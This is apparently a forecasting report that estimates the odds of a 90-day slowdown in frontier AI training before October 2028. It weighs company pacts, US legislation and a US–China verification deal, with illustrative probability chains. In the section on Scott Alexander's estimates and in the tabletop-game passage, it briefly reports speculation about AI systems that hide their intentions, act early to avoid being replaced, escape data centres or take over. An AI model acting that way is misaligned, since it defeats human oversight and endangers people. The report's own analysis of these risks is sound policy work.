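A few politicians have asked for much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, endorsed her call. Senator Bernie Sanders has also demanded a pause. After voters restricted data centres in dozens of local ballots in November, he called for a national ban, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*.

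A data-centre ban could delay powerful AI for longer than a pause would. If computing power stopped growing at the start of the 18-month scenario in Gan's earlier paper, the scenario would take about 32 months under the paper's equation. That is a delay of nearly 14 months, compared with five for a year-long pause. A real ban would cause a shorter delay, since companies could put better chips in existing data centres or build new ones abroad. It would also be hard to score, because companies could keep training at full capacity on the machines they had. The reference question should therefore count a ban only if it made them cancel or postpone training runs.

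### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, gives them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. They can now choose which bills get a hearing, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need five Republican votes there. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so they would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate if everyone votes.

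The veto is the most important factor on this route, because a forecaster can't count on a new president taking office before the reference question closes. Trump's term ends nearly three weeks after that, on 20 January 2029.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Congress would pass a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who led him to defeat, and because AI companies are softening their opposition to regulation.

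National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more doubtful, citing the veto, the 60-vote rule and disagreements among Democrats over whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks or make them liable for harm. Many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election, and comprehensive legislation may be out of reach unless a major incident occurs. Investors don't seem to expect a halt either, since analysts cited in Revell's *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) thought capital spending on AI would stay strong in 2027.

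Even if Hashim is right, the reference question could still resolve No, because a rule that requires approval before release lets a company keep training while it waits. For a Yes, the bill would have to require approval before training or let a regulator suspend training, and three companies would then have to be delayed for 90 days.

The table lists the steps, with illustrative chances based only on what was known on 1 June 2026. Each chance is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

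| Step | Who can block it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on training becomes a serious option in Washington | Congressional leaders and the president, unless an incident forces the issue | 30% |
| The limit becomes law, or the president orders it | For a law: the House, 41 senators or a presidential veto. For an order: the president | 20% |
| It binds at least three of the five companies by 3 October 2028 | Courts, and the agency that writes the rules | 60% |
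| It lasts 90 days | The president, Congress or a court | 80% |

The product is 2.9%, and anything from 1% to 6% would be reasonable. The second figure is low because the administration opposed binding safety rules and Republicans then controlled Congress. If the midterms raise that figure to 30%, the product becomes 4.3%.

The best sign that a slowdown had become more likely would be wording that limits training, rather than release, in a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation. Public support from five or more Republican senators would also raise the chance, as would a statement from Trump that he would sign. A law confined to audits and incident reports could raise the chance by giving officials better information about danger, or lower it by letting Congress feel that it had dealt with the problem.

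### Talks with China

By May 2026 the US and Chinese governments had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva two years earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

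It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two countries would use a dialogue there to share methods of testing AI and set up direct alerts for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, but there appear to be no reports of a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

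In its own account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two governments are getting better at talking about AI accidents. So far they have not publicly discussed a limit on training, and a rule about military decisions would not limit training.

Chinese reactions to the pacing proposals give little hope of a quick change. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing in September, the state-affiliated newspaper *Global Times* described his plan as a Cold War tactic meant to hold back Chinese technology and keep Beijing from helping to write the rules, ynet reported. The attack suggests that a proposal written by American companies would start at a disadvantage, though it doesn't show what Xi would accept in private.

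American analysts disagree about whether China wants limits on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts, partly because China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China strongly favours arms control on AI because it plans to cheat while American companies obey the law. If the first view is correct, China will refuse to sign an agreement, but if Dodge and Hochberg are correct, it will sign readily and its signature will mean little without inspection. China's willingness to accept inspectors would therefore be much better evidence that it intends to comply than its willingness to sign.

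Some Americans would not want a deal even with an honest partner. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks on crisis management but warns against any enforceable limit, because other countries could use it to catch up.

### No treaty, perhaps an emergency deal

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the physicists who founded the AI-risk company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators and found that they do not expect a US–China treaty on AI. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Ratification takes a two-thirds vote, so Democrats would need 12 Republicans, as they would to override a veto, and Trump would first have to send the treaty to the Senate. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports talks and wants loss of control on the agenda, also wrote before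 the September meeting that no one should expect the meeting to produce a treaty.

The Harrises expect some kind of deal, but only after people have died. In their example, a rogue AI cuts power to 93 million people for a month and two million die. Trump then goes directly to Xi, and the two agree to stop. The brothers want the United States to prepare the means to enforce such a deal, because nobody will have time to invent them after a disaster.

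This forecast has some historical support. The Council on Foreign Relations says that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing of substance until the missile crisis of 1962, and then produced a hotline and a test ban treaty within nine months. That slightly overstates the crisis's role, since the two powers had already informally stopped testing in 1958 without such a scare. If an AI deal also took nine months, the disaster would have to happen by early January 2028 to leave time for a 90-day halt. Panicked leaders might move faster, but they might also blame each other, particularly if one country's system had killed the other's citizens.

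Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that governments may not slow AI development without a more harmful incident than the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in killed no one, and within ten weeks Trump had gone from suggesting controls on AI to ruling out measures to slow it.

Ordinary diplomacy would barely finish before the deadline of 3 October 2028. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the process is likely to take at least one to two years and unlikely to end in a single treaty. If it took two years from the September summit, it would end about a week before the deadline. At least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and security services have a stake, and none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. The American testing programme is voluntary and incomplete, so negotiators on both sides lack a counterpart who could judge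 whether a model was dangerous.

### How either side would know

Each government would need a way to detect secret training programmes. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. They would need other ways to find undeclared sites. An inspector with enough access to confirm compliance may also see information worth stealing. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not yet exist.

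The AI Futures Project has sketched an ambitious proposal called Plan A. Both countries would declare their computing power, let inspectors audit their data centres, train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. They would sign the agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, so the reference question would resolve No even under this plan.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such a pause could hold. In Gan's scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheats, the leader must notice and restart before the follower overtakes it.

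In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it weakens as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research moves at speed *a*, the initial gap is *G* and diffusion closes a share δ of it per month, a halted leader stays ahead for

T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

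Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. When *u* is about 3.9, *T* is twice the original lead, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Gan took the 12-month assumption from the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of diffusion to reproduce it. In the full version of the model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

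If everyone honours a pause, the gap stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power and catches up faster. Cheating therefore becomes more tempting as the pause goes on, and inspectors have to work harder to deter it.

The paper turns this into a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. A cheat discovered in time leads to a race. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of discovery, *p*, satisfies

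1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which gives a *p* of at least 32%. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so "deterrence" here means only that cheating is a bad bet on average. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and neither country will spend more than that on inspection.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection, per country | Within the limit of 1.5? |
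|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches the limit at month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for inspection.

The date is only as good as the inputs, and small changes move it a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
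|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Catastrophe risks come from the model's own high-risk scenario | 10.4, and it holds only from month 6.1 |
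| The same, with a lower-risk scenario | 0.1 |

The start is late in the high-risk scenario because the leader's threat to resume racing if another party cheats isn't believable until safety research has made racing more survivable. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the cheater win than join in.

Gan presents the dates as illustrations and says the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In its main scenario, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would be overtaken but would still reach the final milestone first. The direction of the result is more convincing than the figure of 18.9 months. If computing power keeps growing, a long pause gets harder to police, so a treaty would have to limit chips or improve inspection over time.

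The model is more encouraging on the reference question than its title suggests. A pause fixed at 90 days would end long before a secret programme had the 12 months it needs. Even a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up if it started six months behind. Even if inspectors found nothing, the leader would still be ahead when it restarted, though by less. If the two countries started level, however, the first to cheat would be ahead at once. Poor verification is a strong reason to doubt a five-year pause but a much weaker reason to doubt a three-month one, although politicians may demand the same proof for both.

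The model also partly supports R Street's worry about limits that bind only Americans. If the follower keeps racing, a cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader when models are most dangerous and lets the follower catch up. But reserving 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety lowers that chance to 41%. A US law that didn't bind China could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how Congress wrote it.

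### The odds of an agreement

The steps below again use only what was known on 1 June 2026, and the probabilities are illustrative. A US order that carries out a deal with China belongs here, not under the domestic route, to avoid counting it twice.

| Step | Who can block it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| An incident alarms both leaders enough to negotiate limits, early enough to meet the deadline | Either leader, by blaming the other country | 10% |
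| They agree to limit training | Either leader, or security officials who reject inspection | 30% |
| Washington applies the limit to at least three of the five companies by 3 October 2028 | 34 senators if it is a treaty; the courts if it is an order | 50% |
| It lasts 90 days | Either government, by restarting | 80% |

Together these give 1.2%, and a range of about 0.5% to 3% seems fair. Most of the uncertainty is in the first step. Someone who thinks a mass-casualty AI incident is likely by early 2028 should give a much higher figure, and should probably also raise the domestic estimate, since the same incident would alarm Congress.

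The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again before their trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A written text on AI, a named technical official on each side, or a joint trial of inspection at a single data centre would be a good sign. A better sign would be either government using the incident channel to report a real accident of its own, because the admission would do that government some harm.

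Chip policy is the issue most likely to derail the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), and Beijing threatened countermeasures. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion, for example by guarding research secrets better, lengthens it to 14.9. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement slightly easier to police, but they also give China a reason not to sign one.

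## Combining the steps into one probability

The worked estimates for the three routes were 2.4% for an agreement among companies, 2.9% for a domestic law or order and 1.2% for a deal with China. The chance that at least one succeeds must be between 2.9%, the largest estimate, and 6.5%, the sum of all three, however the routes are related. But one frightening incident could push all three routes forward at once, and three separate chains of steps don't show this well, so a second calculation starts with the incident.

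### A calculation that starts with an incident

These figures for the company route are illustrations, and they again use only what was known on 1 June 2026:

- 50% that a trigger event happens in time to matter
- 40% that at least three of the five companies then agree to hold back training, or 10% if there is no trigger event
- 60% that companies which have agreed find legal cover
- 50% that the arrangement holds for 90 days before 2029.

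The two cases are worked out separately and added:

with a trigger event: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06

without one: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015

The total probability is 7.5%. Four fifths of it comes from the case with a trigger event. The company route would have a 12% chance if such an event were certain and a 3% chance if it were impossible.

This is about three times the earlier estimate for the same route, mostly because legal cover is given a higher probability. The earlier estimate used a 25% chance that companies would find protection or accept the risk before they had settled any terms. Here they seek cover after agreeing, and three companies with a draft contract would press officials much harder. That supports a higher figure, but not clearly one as high as 60%. With 25%, the result would drop to 3.1%. The probability for the last step is lower than in the earlier estimate,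 which used 80% based on four famous pauses that may be famous because they lasted. With 80% for that step, the result would be 12%.

The probabilities for the government routes are also higher than before, at 5% for a domestic order and 4% for an international deal. Raising the chance that a limit on training becomes a serious option in Washington from 30% to a little over 50% brings the earlier domestic chain to 5%. Raising the chance of an incident that alarms both leaders from one in ten to one in three brings the earlier international chain to 4%. So the new figures suit a forecaster who thinks serious AI incidents are likely, and anyone who disagrees could keep the earlier ones.

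The total depends on how often the routes succeed together.

| Relation between the routes | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The government routes succeed only when the company route does | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| All three are independent | 1 − 0.925 × 0.95 × 0.96 | 15.6% |
| No two can succeed together | 7.5% + 5% + 4% | 16.5% |

A shared trigger event moves the answer only slightly toward the top row. Suppose the domestic route has an 8% chance after a trigger event and 2% otherwise, and the international route 7% and 1%, which keeps their averages at 5% and 4%. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 24.7% after a trigger event and 5.9% without one. The average is 15.3%, compared with 15.6% for full independence. The difference is small because each route usually fails even after a trigger event, so two rarely succeed together.

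The total would be much lower only if one route led to another. For example, Congress might turn a company agreement into law, or companies might sign a contract to carry out a presidential order. Both are plausible, but they would have to account for most of the government successes to bring the total down to 10%. At that total, only 2.5 of the 9 percentage points for the government routes could come from cases in which the companies had not agreed.

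The running estimate for 1 June 2026 is nevertheless 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. It is a compromise between the two sets of figures, above the cautious set's maximum of 6.5% and towards the lower end of the range from 7.5% to 16.5%. It is also within the 3% to 15% range that the historical record supported. The arithmetic gives no reason to choose 10% over 8% or 13%.

### Long chains and vivid stories

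Breaking a forecast into steps can make an outcome look far too unlikely if the steps are treated as independent. Ten independent steps with a 70% chance each have about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of all succeeding. But suppose every step depends on whether the companies' leaders are badly frightened, and the steps are otherwise independent. If there is a 50% chance that the leaders are frightened, and each step has a 95% chance if they are and a 45% chance if they aren't, the average for each step is still 70%, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 30%.

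The same thing can happen in the short chain for the company route. There, the chance of legal cover was 60% and the chance of lasting 90 days was 50%, with or without a trigger event. If a trigger event also made officials more lenient and companies more patient, the figures might be 80% and 70% after one and 40% and 30% without one. The averages stay the same, but the result rises from 7.5% to 11.8%.

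The remedy is to estimate each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. This is hard because the earlier steps can describe a very unusual world. If three rival companies have signed a joint pause, for example, the usual reluctance of antitrust officials may not be a good guide to how they would act. It also helps to use fewer steps and, when a factor affects several of them, to calculate the probability separately for each way that factor could turn out.

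A vivid story causes the opposite error. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely, because all the details have to come true. Psychologists call rating the detailed version as more probable the conjunction fallacy. The Harris brothers' example of a deal after a month-long blackout shows how quickly the probability shrinks. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an incident that alarms both Trump and Xi. If one such incident in five is a blackout, and half of those hit the United States, the chance of an American blackout is 1%. With a 30% chance that the leaders then agree to limit training, the story has a probability of 0.3%. The story usefully illustrates how a deal could come about, but a forecaster who finds it convincing should estimate the chance that any alarming incident leads to a deal.

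The problem remains even when research supports each detail. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, the writer Jessica Dai recalled school debates in which both teams argued that everyone would die, one if a law passed and the other if it didn't. Research supported every link in their arguments, and the conclusions were still absurd, she said. Dai and her guest, Saffron Huang, were discussing *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a race to build superintelligent AI. Huang found it hard to tell which parts of the smooth narrative its writers would defend, and which claims rested on which research.

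The two errors don't cancel out. A forecaster may break unfamiliar routes into long chains of steps but accept the one they have seen described in detail without breaking it down. The comparison between routes will then be wrong, even if the total looks sensible.

### Scott Alexander's estimates

Few people have published probabilities for a pause together with their reasons. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, did so in *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He gave a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided that day to seek one and approached China. The pause would have to satisfy both governments and most of the AI safety community.

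In favour of a deal, he noted that Chinese leaders have officially said they worry about AI, mainly about unemployment but sometimes about human survival. China is also behind, so nearly anything that gives it more time helps it. Against a deal, he had heard from China experts in Washington that Beijing is notoriously difficult to negotiate with, and he expected the Trump administration to mishandle the talks somehow. Inspection schemes could also have flaws that nobody had spotted, or leaders could refuse to trust schemes that worked.

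He gave a much higher figure, 40%, for the two countries agreeing to such a pause before AI passes the "point of no return", after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This leaves time for a disaster, a growing sense that AI is moving too fast, or a different American government. He thought any Democrat would probably be more open to talks than Trump. His main reasons for doubt were that US technology companies are powerful lobbyists and that an agreement with "Pause AI" in its title would likely be a mediocre compromise.

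The 40% depends partly on a warning shot, which Astral Codex Ten defines as an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the 11 September 2001 attacks or the arrival of COVID in March 2020. Alexander put the chance of one before the point of no return at 50%. AI systems fail in bizarre ways, and he thinks their usefulness is growing faster than their common sense, so one may do something horrible before it is capable enough to hide its intentions. Even a calculating AI might take the risk of acting early if it expected a newer model to replace it. But a warning shot may not happen, because people may be slow to give AI control of anything important, or a superintelligent system may emerge inside a laboratory and wait. Companies can also dismiss small failures as ordinary bugs.

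His 50% happens to match the chance of a trigger event used above, but the two events are very different. A trigger event can be much less severe than a shock on the scale of 2001, but it has to happen within 31 months. In Alexander's most likely scenario, the point of no return comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

This difference in time also explains most of the gap between his 40% and the 4% used here for an international deal. As a rough illustration, a constant yearly chance that adds up to 40% over 15 years gives about 8% for the 2.59 years to the end of 2028. The figure for that period is probably lower, because Trump remains president throughout and Alexander's hopes rest partly on a successor. His standard is also stricter than the reference question's, because a badly designed pause could still produce a "yes". He is less optimistic about a complete stop than about a slow,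 agreed rate of training, so much of what he calls a pause is called pacing here.

Alexander had estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% before he considered a pause realistic. A 40% chance of a pause would cut this to 12% (20% × 0.6) if a pause removed all the danger and were equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds, but he rejects both assumptions. Slow progress and plenty of warning shots would make a pause more likely, but they would also make researchers more likely to solve the safety problem anyway, so a pause is most likely in worlds where it is least needed. He also thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries, and postponement doesn't lower the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. He suspects that his real figure is now a few points below 20% but rounds it back up, and admits that he may simply be attached to the number.

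The problem of dependent steps also arises here. Even someone certain that a pause was coming would have to consider what sort of world would produce it before subtracting its benefits from the risk.

### A workshop in 2023 and a survey in 2025

Two small group exercises covered related questions. In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how quickly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. In "The Pause Perdures", for example, society has chosen to keep AI at about the level of a slightly better GPT-4, and laws and institutions enforce the limit. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030. Experts named the developments that would make each scenario more likely. Mixed teams of experts and professional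 forecasters then estimated the likelihood of those developments and of possible policy responses.

About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average. The medians most relevant to a slowdown were:

| Event | Median |
|---|---|
| Three of the largest laboratories jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% |
| The US and China sign a treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% |
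| The US restricts the computing power allowed in training runs by 2025, if a moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% |
| The same, if none happens | 10% |

The 50% forecast now looks badly wrong. With less than a month left, the closest thing to such a commitment is the White House accord, which falls well short. The forecast on the public Metaculus version of the question, which closed a year earlier, was only 10%. The extra year doesn't explain the gap, since at a constant rate it would raise the 10% only to about 14%. People who had spent two days imagining how laboratories might cooperate may have found cooperation easier to believe in, but with so few answers, a single optimistic team would have the same effect.

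The group also erred in the other direction, giving a 15% chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden imposed such a rule within months through an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Both results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about what to expect now.

The comparison between 30% and 10% has held up better. Participants expected an incident to triple the chance of an otherwise unlikely policy, and in the illustration above, a company agreement is four times as likely after a trigger event. But the workshop counted a disaster as a "moderate catastrophe" if it led just one head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants gave that an 80% chance by 2030. An event that likely is unlikely to transform politics every time it happens, which is a reason to set the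 probability of a company agreement after a trigger event well below one half.

The other exercise was a pilot survey that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published in August 2025. It concerned a sudden acceleration of AI, not a slowdown. Eight experienced AI forecasters and ten "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record on general questions) estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. That would mean some two-year period before 2029 brought as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute measures how much more computing power an older method would need to match a newer model, so it includes gains from better algorithms as well as bigger machines.

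The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would reach that level, not about what would follow. But they remained far apart on extreme effects on society under every assumption about speed, even that progress became ten times faster. For events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year, the experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%.

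This suggests that a capability jump may not work as a trigger event by itself. Two executives could agree on how fast an acceleration was but disagree about whether it risked a catastrophe or only meant a better product. If the chance of a threefold acceleration is 8% to 20%, most of the 50% probability of a trigger event has to come from incidents.

However, the survey's numbers are out of date. The participants were thinking about AI as it stood shortly after the release of GPT-5. METR also called the results only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. By July 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median estimate that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He also noted that METR's main measure of AI progress had reached the limit of what it could measure (interview in 80,000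 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

### Scenarios without probabilities

The best-known accounts of an AI slowdown are scenarios, which show how events could fit together. *AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo's group, has two endings. In one, companies and governments keep racing and humanity dies out. In the other, the leading American company slows down after finding that it can't trust its AI, and people survive, but very few of them hold power. A note at the end, which Reboot quotes, calls the scenario "a forecast, not recommendation". Even so, including a slowdown ending doesn't mean that the group gave a slowdown a 50% chance. Alexander writes in *My AI Opinions* that he said at the time there was only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario describes, but that isn't an estimate of whether anyone would slow down.

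The sequel, AI Futures Project's July 2026 announcement *AI 2040*, reverses the earlier label by presenting Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". Its six writers want to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander, who contributed some of the text, calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The writers chose to have the United States make only good choices, while other countries behave plausibly and cheat if it would benefit them. Semafor's reviewer thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

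A forecaster therefore can't take a probability from the plan. Its supplements explain the inspection of data centres carefully, but they address whether a deal could work once America wanted it, and American willingness is one of the main things a forecaster has to estimate.

Members of the group have separately put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. In the interview, he said it was unlikely that there would be a major deal with China or that anyone would make the companies go much slower than they could. He guessed that full transparency about research was the least likely part. According to Lawfare, he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

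The range of 5% to 20% can't replace the running estimate. The interview took place on 27 and 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the range may reflect evidence that the June estimate has to leave out. The range is also for a different event. Plan A starts too late to count for the reference question, while a modest company agreement in 2027 would count as a "yes" even though it would be nothing like Plan A.

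Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Most began a few months before AI could automate AI research. About four of the games ended with an international agreement to shut down most data centres and rebuild more slowly, each time because a rogue AI was loose on the internet. In other games, leaders who had let the situation get out of control suddenly reversed course after an event such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late.

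Four in a hundred is close to the 4% used above for an international deal, but it isn't a base rate, because the organisers chose the starting point and some players may have shared the organisers' expectations. The games are useful as a check on the order of events. As in the illustrations above, the shutdowns followed incidents rather than ordinary diplomacy. The games also give some evidence about how long a slowdown might last. Around ten further games began with the US and China already informally agreed on something like Plan A. These went better on average, but in roughly two of them a later American administration removed the limits and the AIs took over.

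Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation and only then turned to China. He considers that order more plausible and a better strategy, because China would take the United States more seriously once the US had made real sacrifices at home. This is another way the routes could succeed together, with the domestic route leading to the international one. An international agreement reached this way would not raise the total probability, since the domestic law would already have settled the question.

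### Conditional forecasts and causal forecasts

Alexander's 15% assumes that the Trump administration wants a pause, and he explained that he was imagining its attitude "magically changing". But many of the worlds in which it really would change its mind contain a terrible incident, which would probably frighten China too and give talks a better chance. A forecaster who multiplied the chance that Washington seeks a deal by Alexander's 15% would therefore get too low an answer.

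A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens. A causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), is the probability of Y if someone made X happen and left everything before it unchanged. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains the difference with an election. Suppose people expect a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The reason could be that Democratic policies hurt the economy, or that an already weak economy could help the Democrats win and then stay weak.

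The same confusion can arise over a slowdown. Suppose Congress may pass a law requiring safety audits, and the law has no effect on whether companies slow down. An incident makes both the law and a slowdown more likely. The figures are invented.

| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, audit law | 30% | 16% |
| Incident, no audit law | 20% | 16% |
| No incident, audit law | 5% | 4% |
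| No incident, no audit law | 45% | 4% |

The overall chance of a slowdown is 10%. It is 14.3% among cases with an audit law and 7.7% among cases without one. The law appears to nearly double the chance but has no effect on it, so passing the law in every case would leave the chance at 10%.

The right number depends on the purpose. Someone who learns only that the law has passed should raise their forecast to 14.3%, because its passage is evidence of an incident. Someone deciding whether to campaign for the law, in the hope of a slowdown, needs the causal figure, which shows no benefit. Someone who already knows about the incident should stay at 16% when the law passes, because the law adds no new information and raising the forecast again would count the incident twice.

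The table also suggests a way to get a causal forecast from conditional ones. Once the cases are separated by whether there was an incident, the apparent effect of the law disappears. In practice, several variables could distort the comparison, and ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, too many to ask a person about. A computer could work through them, but the answer would still be wrong if the list of variables left out an important cause.

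Nobody can check a causal forecast about the real world directly, because only one history happens. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about competing civilisations. They gave forecasters a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. For causal questions, they copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and ran the copy. They could then score the forecast against what happened in that copy.

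### AI forecasters on conditional questions

AI systems are now a serious alternative to human experts for forecasting ordinary questions. An AI from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two people, and Alexander judged people and AIs to be statistically tied (Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). On 5 September an AI won the summer cup, the first AI to win one of these seasonal contests, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

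People dispute whether this makes AIs equal to the best human forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison used human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, while the AIs had kept improving. The objection is fair, though the company has an obvious interest in the matter. A forecaster who works with Preseen, and so has the opposite interest, also considers the tournaments closer to exhibition matches than strict tests. He finds that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident (Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026)).

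A combined slowdown estimate consists largely of conditional questions. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute around 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, as Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten in late 2026. The institute's experts told him they expected gradual improvement. They still rated AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, would not guess how it compared with a person of average intelligence, and were preparing a better test.

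The Freeciv results are an early indication that causal questions are hard to forecast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no change to the game. When the experimenters switched a civilisation's government to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. The phrasing of the question was not the problem, because adding an irrelevant condition left the score at 0.165. One poor score shouldn't settle the matter, since Lee and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations and found a small positive gain from the interventions for all nine models on their own measure. The game also has nothing comparable to a chief executive acting out of fear.

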